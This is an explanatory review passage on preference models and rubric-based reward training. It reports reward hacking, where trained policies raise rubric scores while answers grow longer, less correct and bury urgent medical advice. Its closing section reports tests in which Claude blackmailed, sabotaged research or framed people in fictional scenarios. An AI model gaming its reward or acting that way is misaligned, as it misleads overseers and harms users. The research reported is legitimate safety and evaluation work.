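*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) falls between using a fixed list of attributes and discovering them openly. It uses 19 attributes chosen in advance but learns from Reddit votes how much each one matters in a particular community. Nine describe style, including formality, humour and sarcasm. The other ten are values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, security and achievement.

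Nobody had to rate comments on these attributes. A large Llama model rewrote each comment at different levels of one attribute while trying to keep everything else the same. Small models learned from these pairs to recognise the attribute. The preference model then combines their internal representations, with weights that depend on the context. (ArmoRM's weights depend on the prompt in a similar way.)

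Across 45 communities, PrefPalette correctly predicted which of two comments had more net votes 84.9% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a similar model without attributes. The gain was larger in r/humor, where accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.4%. The learned weights are often plausible. For example, sarcasm is important in r/MaliciousCompliance and verbosity in r/AskHistorians.

The weights can still be misleading if the list lacks an attribute that influences people's preferences. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their 19 attributes leave out factual correctness. Readers of r/AskHistorians may vote for well-researched answers, which tend to be long, and a model with no attribute for research could assign the weight to verbosity instead. The correlation between verbosity and votes in that subreddit was only 0.12.

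### What comparisons can't reveal

Discovery removes the need to list attributes in advance, but like any use of comparisons, it can find only attributes on which the collected responses differ. Movva and colleagues call the differences present in a dataset its "measurable preferences". PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions, but PRISM's responses differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differ more in content and values. This is probably because the two projects generated their responses differently.

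PCA can also miss a difference that is important but rare. Suppose two responses differ in tone by 2 units in one comparison out of 100, and in length by 1 unit in every comparison. The variance is 0.04 for tone and 1 for length, so PCA ranks tone far below length, even if tone decides the choice every time it differs. A difference must also appear in the embeddings to be found. Movva and colleagues removed maths and coding questions from their data partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Their method may therefore miss correctness, one of the first attributes most developers would list.

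A direction that predicts choices well may not match any value people would name. In a model like Barreto and colleagues', humour and brevity can be replaced by two features equal to their sum and their difference. Someone who cares only about humour then has a weight of 0.5 on each, and every prediction stays the same, so nobody can tell from the choices which pair of features is the real one. PCA gives a single set only because it requires directions to be at right angles and ordered by variance, and there is no reason why human values should follow that rule.

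Naming a feature can also introduce errors. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts, so the result may not mean that annotators didn't care about the environment. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write examples of the same concepts and derived a direction from each set. The two directions for repetition were partly opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.25.

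A feature may be unrelated to the responses' content. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for LoRe, a method much like Barreto and colleagues', put brackets and quotation marks around rejected responses but not chosen ones. The model learned to detect the punctuation and achieved about 98% accuracy, which fell to about 59% when the formatting was corrected.

The attributes also depend on whose choices are in the data. Flippant jokes raise a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. Collecting more comparisons from the same people doesn't solve this. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its loss on the whole population. With many raters, it shrinks roughly in proportion to

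$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)},$$

where $m$ is the number of raters and $n$ the number of comparisons from each. The two variances measure how much the loss varies within one person's choices and between people. If both are 1, then 1,000 comparisons from 100 people give a value of 0.105, while one comparison from each of 1,000 people gives 0.045. In practice, each rater has to make several choices before a model can learn that person's weights. The bound also assumes that raters are a random sample of the people the model will serve, so recruiting more of them from the same narrow group doesn't help.

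A developer can look for attributes before paying for any preference labels, because Movva and colleagues' method can describe how responses differ without knowing which ones people chose. If every description concerns formatting or length, the developer can generate more varied responses before hiring annotators. But the method describes only differences present in the responses, so the developer will notice that tone is missing only if they think to look for it.

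## Writing separate criteria for each prompt

The methods in the previous section look for attributes that apply across a whole dataset. Rubric-based training instead gives each prompt its own *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for judging responses to that prompt. For the question about losing ten kilograms in two weeks, a rubric could reward answers that ask about eating disorders, a criterion that would make no sense for a question about poaching an egg.

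Rubrics became well known as a way of testing models. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped build it, and that it has 48,562 different criteria. According to TechRound, each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, and a judge based on GPT-4.1 checks the responses.

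Later that year, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used rubrics to train models (*Rubrics as Rewards*, 2025). Developers mostly do this where no program can check an answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also describes projects in mathematics, where rubrics can penalise faulty reasoning behind a correct answer.

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues first had language models write criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, using a reference answer to each prompt. One medical prompt gives a man's weight and blood results and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he needs in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the problem too fast is dangerous. The prompt's rubric therefore has one criterion for applying the formula and another for recommending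 about 150 units. A general correctness rating would depend on whether the annotator knew about this danger.

Next, an AI judge decides whether each response meets each criterion, checking the criteria either all together or one at a time. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend separate checks to reduce the risk of a halo effect. Judges still make many mistakes. In the paper's tests, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions about chemistry exam answers. On reports by AI research tools, agreement between two judges had a kappa of 0.53, and they disagreed more about critical analysis than about whether a report listed the right items.

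Finally, the verdicts become a reward, usually through a normalised weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}\right).$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$ (negative for a penalty), and $s_i$ is 1 if the criterion applies to the response and 0 otherwise. The table applies an invented rubric to the four-sentence diet answer from earlier, which claimed that lemon juice burns fat.

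| Criterion | Points | Applies? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the target is unsafe | +5 | Yes |
| Suggests a safer rate of weight loss | +4 | Yes |
| Asks about any history of eating disorders | +3 | No |
| Makes a false claim about losing weight | −4 | Yes |

The reward is (5 + 4 − 4)/12, or 0.42. Without the lemon juice it would be 9/12, or 0.75.

Some projects give points for avoiding each penalty and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all the points. The diet answer then scores 9/16 with the lemon juice and 13/16 without it. The choice of formula makes no difference to GRPO, which normalises the rewards for each prompt, unless a response's penalties exceed its points and the first formula raises its score to zero.

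Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better than the weighted sum, but a single rating doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

### Whether separate criteria help

When Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several kinds of reward, prompt-specific rubrics did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise. The next table compares policies trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. In all five cases the judge gave a single overall rating.

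| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models wrote rubrics as useful as the physicians' when they had a reference answer to work from. Without one, their rubrics were hardly better than giving the judge a reference answer and no rubric. (Gunjal and colleagues call that 0.3-point difference significant, but it looks negligible.)

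HealthBench scores also favour policies trained on rubrics, because HealthBench uses rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and in the main tests, so a policy that learned to exploit its mistakes would have scored well. Better evidence comes from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where rubric training raised accuracy by up to 7% relative to training on the judge's unaided ratings.

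### The cost of writing and judging

Experts take much longer to write a rubric than to rate a response. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 rubrics. Each rubric took 17.7 minutes on average and cost about $29.50 at $100 an hour, while OpenAI's o3 model wrote rubrics for two cents each. At these prices, rubrics for the 20,166 prompts in Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset would cost about $595,000 from clinicians and $400 from o3. Checking adds to the cost of human-written rubrics. For each case, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, allowed an hour of physicians' time, half of it for two reviewers, and paid about 11,000 yen.

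The two-cent price excludes the cost of any reference answers. In *RubiCap* (2026), which trains models to describe images, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote rubrics for 50,000 images for $110.75. Generating the example descriptions for those rubrics cost another $517.44.

A rubric can score any number of responses, including those of later policies, so the cost of writing it falls per response as it is reused. But an AI judge has to check every response against every criterion. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, and their rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. Checking each criterion separately would take 120 verdicts per prompt, or about 2.4 million for one pass through the medical dataset. The main judge in *JHealthBench-L* gave about 7,300 verdicts an hour on one GPU. At that rate, one pass would take about 330 GPU hours. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and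 colleagues (2026) found that judging took longer than any other stage of training they measured.

Evidence on the quality of cheap rubrics is mixed. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), which describes a medical model, reports 92.7% consistency between model-written and expert rubrics on 100 cases. However, GPT-4.1 assessed the consistency, and *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics closer to the experts' don't necessarily lead to better judgements. It also found that models write weak rubrics without extra training or examples. In *RUBAS* (2026), which covers the safety of AI agents, human revision mainly tightened criteria that were too lenient or vague.

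Human-written rubrics aren't always better, though. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) compares them with rubrics that a model drafted from people's exchanges with an AI agent. In writing tasks, where PhD students wrote the human rubrics, the two kinds caught about the same number of faults. In data visualisation, where the researchers hired general workers to write them, the model-drafted rubrics caught 17.9% more.

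### Higher scores, worse answers

A policy can raise its rubric score without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, three frontier models rechecked the criteria the policy had just started to earn credit for. With GPT-4o-mini in medicine, all three rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting half of a two-part criterion or giving credit for a claim the response only implied.

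A more accurate judge reduced the problem but didn't solve it. The three frontier models preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

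The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can go wrong. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics also favored inclusion, giving it 76% of the weight. Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies that met more of these criteria also wrote longer answers with more false claims, but they didn't test whether changing the balance would help.

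*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. An emergency referral and a reminder to drink water may earn the same number of points, but the reminder is much easier to get right. A policy can therefore make up for missing the important decision by adding easy advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. *Coverage*, the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. *Appropriateness*, the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care.

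The researchers detected the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The damage varied by subject, and appropriateness rose by 16 points in writing tasks.

A judge may also give credit for something that isn't in the response. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric rewards asking where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit anyway.

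To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Removing the required content therefore made surprisingly little difference to either judge, assuming GPT-5.5 removed all of it. Both judges are small models, and stronger ones may do better.

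### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a method called ProRubric, which divides the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the response satisfies all of it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the sum of their absolute point values. The value $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets a desirable criterion or avoids a penalty. Suppose the diet rubric has a safety group (the warning and the question about eating disorders) and an advice group (the safer rate and no false claims). The four-sentence answer fails one criterion in each group, so it scores 0. If the lemon juice is removed, the answer satisfies the whole advice group and its score rises to 8/16, or 0.5.

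A criterion is now worth pursuing only if the policy is likely to satisfy the rest of its group. If the policy has a 10% chance of satisfying the rest, meeting the criterion earns a tenth of the group's points on average. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and specifies a failure that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
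|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that how the criteria are combined matters. It doesn't show that grouping is best, because a single rating for the whole rubric worked equally well. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, and its answers remained about three times as long as the untrained model's.

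A model trained to copy example responses released with the rubrics did better on this medical test, scoring 66.3 for appropriateness, and it scored about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. But it lost 5 to 6 points on two multiple-choice tests, where ProRubric stayed level or improved.

### Checking the evidence

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the response meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. The response's credit for that criterion is the lowest of the three scores, so a response that never asks where the patient lives should get no credit for a criterion that requires the question. During training, the method also rewrites vague criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails.

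MetaRubric scored 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO on three models tested on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions. Most of that gain doesn't depend on the new reward, because other training algorithms came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric without its changes to the reward. Fan and Yoon ran each training configuration only once. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points on a difficult part of HealthBench and by 2.6 on a dental imaging test.

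Training a new policy with MetaRubric's final rubrics from the start achieved only 5% of MetaRubric's gain on HealthBench and 21% on the dental test. Revising the rubrics as the policy's mistakes change seems to matter, so rubric writing has to continue during training.

### Weights from item response theory

Yazdani and colleagues replace the fixed points with *item response theory*, which testing organisations use to estimate ability from exam answers. Each criterion has a difficulty $b_i$ and a discrimination $a_i$, which measures how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A response of quality $z$ meets the criterion with probability

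$$P(s_i = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_i(z - b_i)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts $a_i$ and $b_i$ from the text of the prompt and criterion, and training updates it as verdicts come in. The reward is the most probable value of $z$ given all the verdicts and a normal prior.

Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, all have a discrimination of 1, and the prior is a standard normal distribution. A response that meets the two easier criteria gets a reward of 0.50, while one that meets the easiest and the hardest gets 0.66. A weighted sum with equal points for each criterion would give both responses 0.67.

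On Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the average share of criteria met across four datasets by 1.7 percentage points compared with a weighted sum. On two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from a single training run. The clearer benefit is that the method needs less judging. When it checked only the most informative half of the criteria, the average stayed within 0.1 points of a fully judged weighted sum. Each training step took 24% to 29% less time than with full judging under the same method, on the two datasets where the researchers measured it. Responses also became shorter.

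The model treats every criterion as a measure of the same underlying quality, an assumption that fits helpfulness and harmlessness poorly. It also ignores how much a criterion matters. A warning that could save someone's life may get little weight if its presence is a poor predictor of how good the rest of the response is. Because the researchers measured success mainly by the share of rubric criteria met, their results don't show whether the method prevents the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

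### What rubrics change about the two limits

With rubrics, one list no longer has to suit every prompt. Coverage depends instead on whoever writes each rubric, and that person can overlook tone just as someone writing a fixed list can. Such gaps may be harder to notice than an attribute missing from a list of five, because they differ from prompt to prompt and nobody is likely to read 20,000 rubrics.

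Annotation cost shifts from rating responses to writing criteria and running a judge. If models do both, people can have very little left to do, but then nothing guarantees that the criteria reflect what people want. A reasonable compromise would be for experts to write reference answers and check a sample of rubrics, mainly for missing penalties.

Most projects still handle trade-offs with a weighted sum, which relies on the assumptions described earlier. The weights can at least vary with the prompt, as ArmoRM's do. But in one of Gunjal and colleagues' tests, removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, which gives little reason to think that model-written weights capture real priorities.

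### Principles with reasons

Developers can also explain their principles to a model instead of scoring it on separate criteria. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic with fictional situations in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do them in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%, but adding discussion of the ethical reasons to the examples lowered it to about 3%. A dataset a tenth of the size, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well and led to better behaviour in a broader assessment. In other experiments, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and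 values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results suggest that a model can apply explained principles to situations nobody listed, which a rubric can't do. However, the tests covered only a few kinds of serious misconduct, and Kutasov and colleagues say good rewards are still needed because the method may not stop a model from exploiting a faulty reward.
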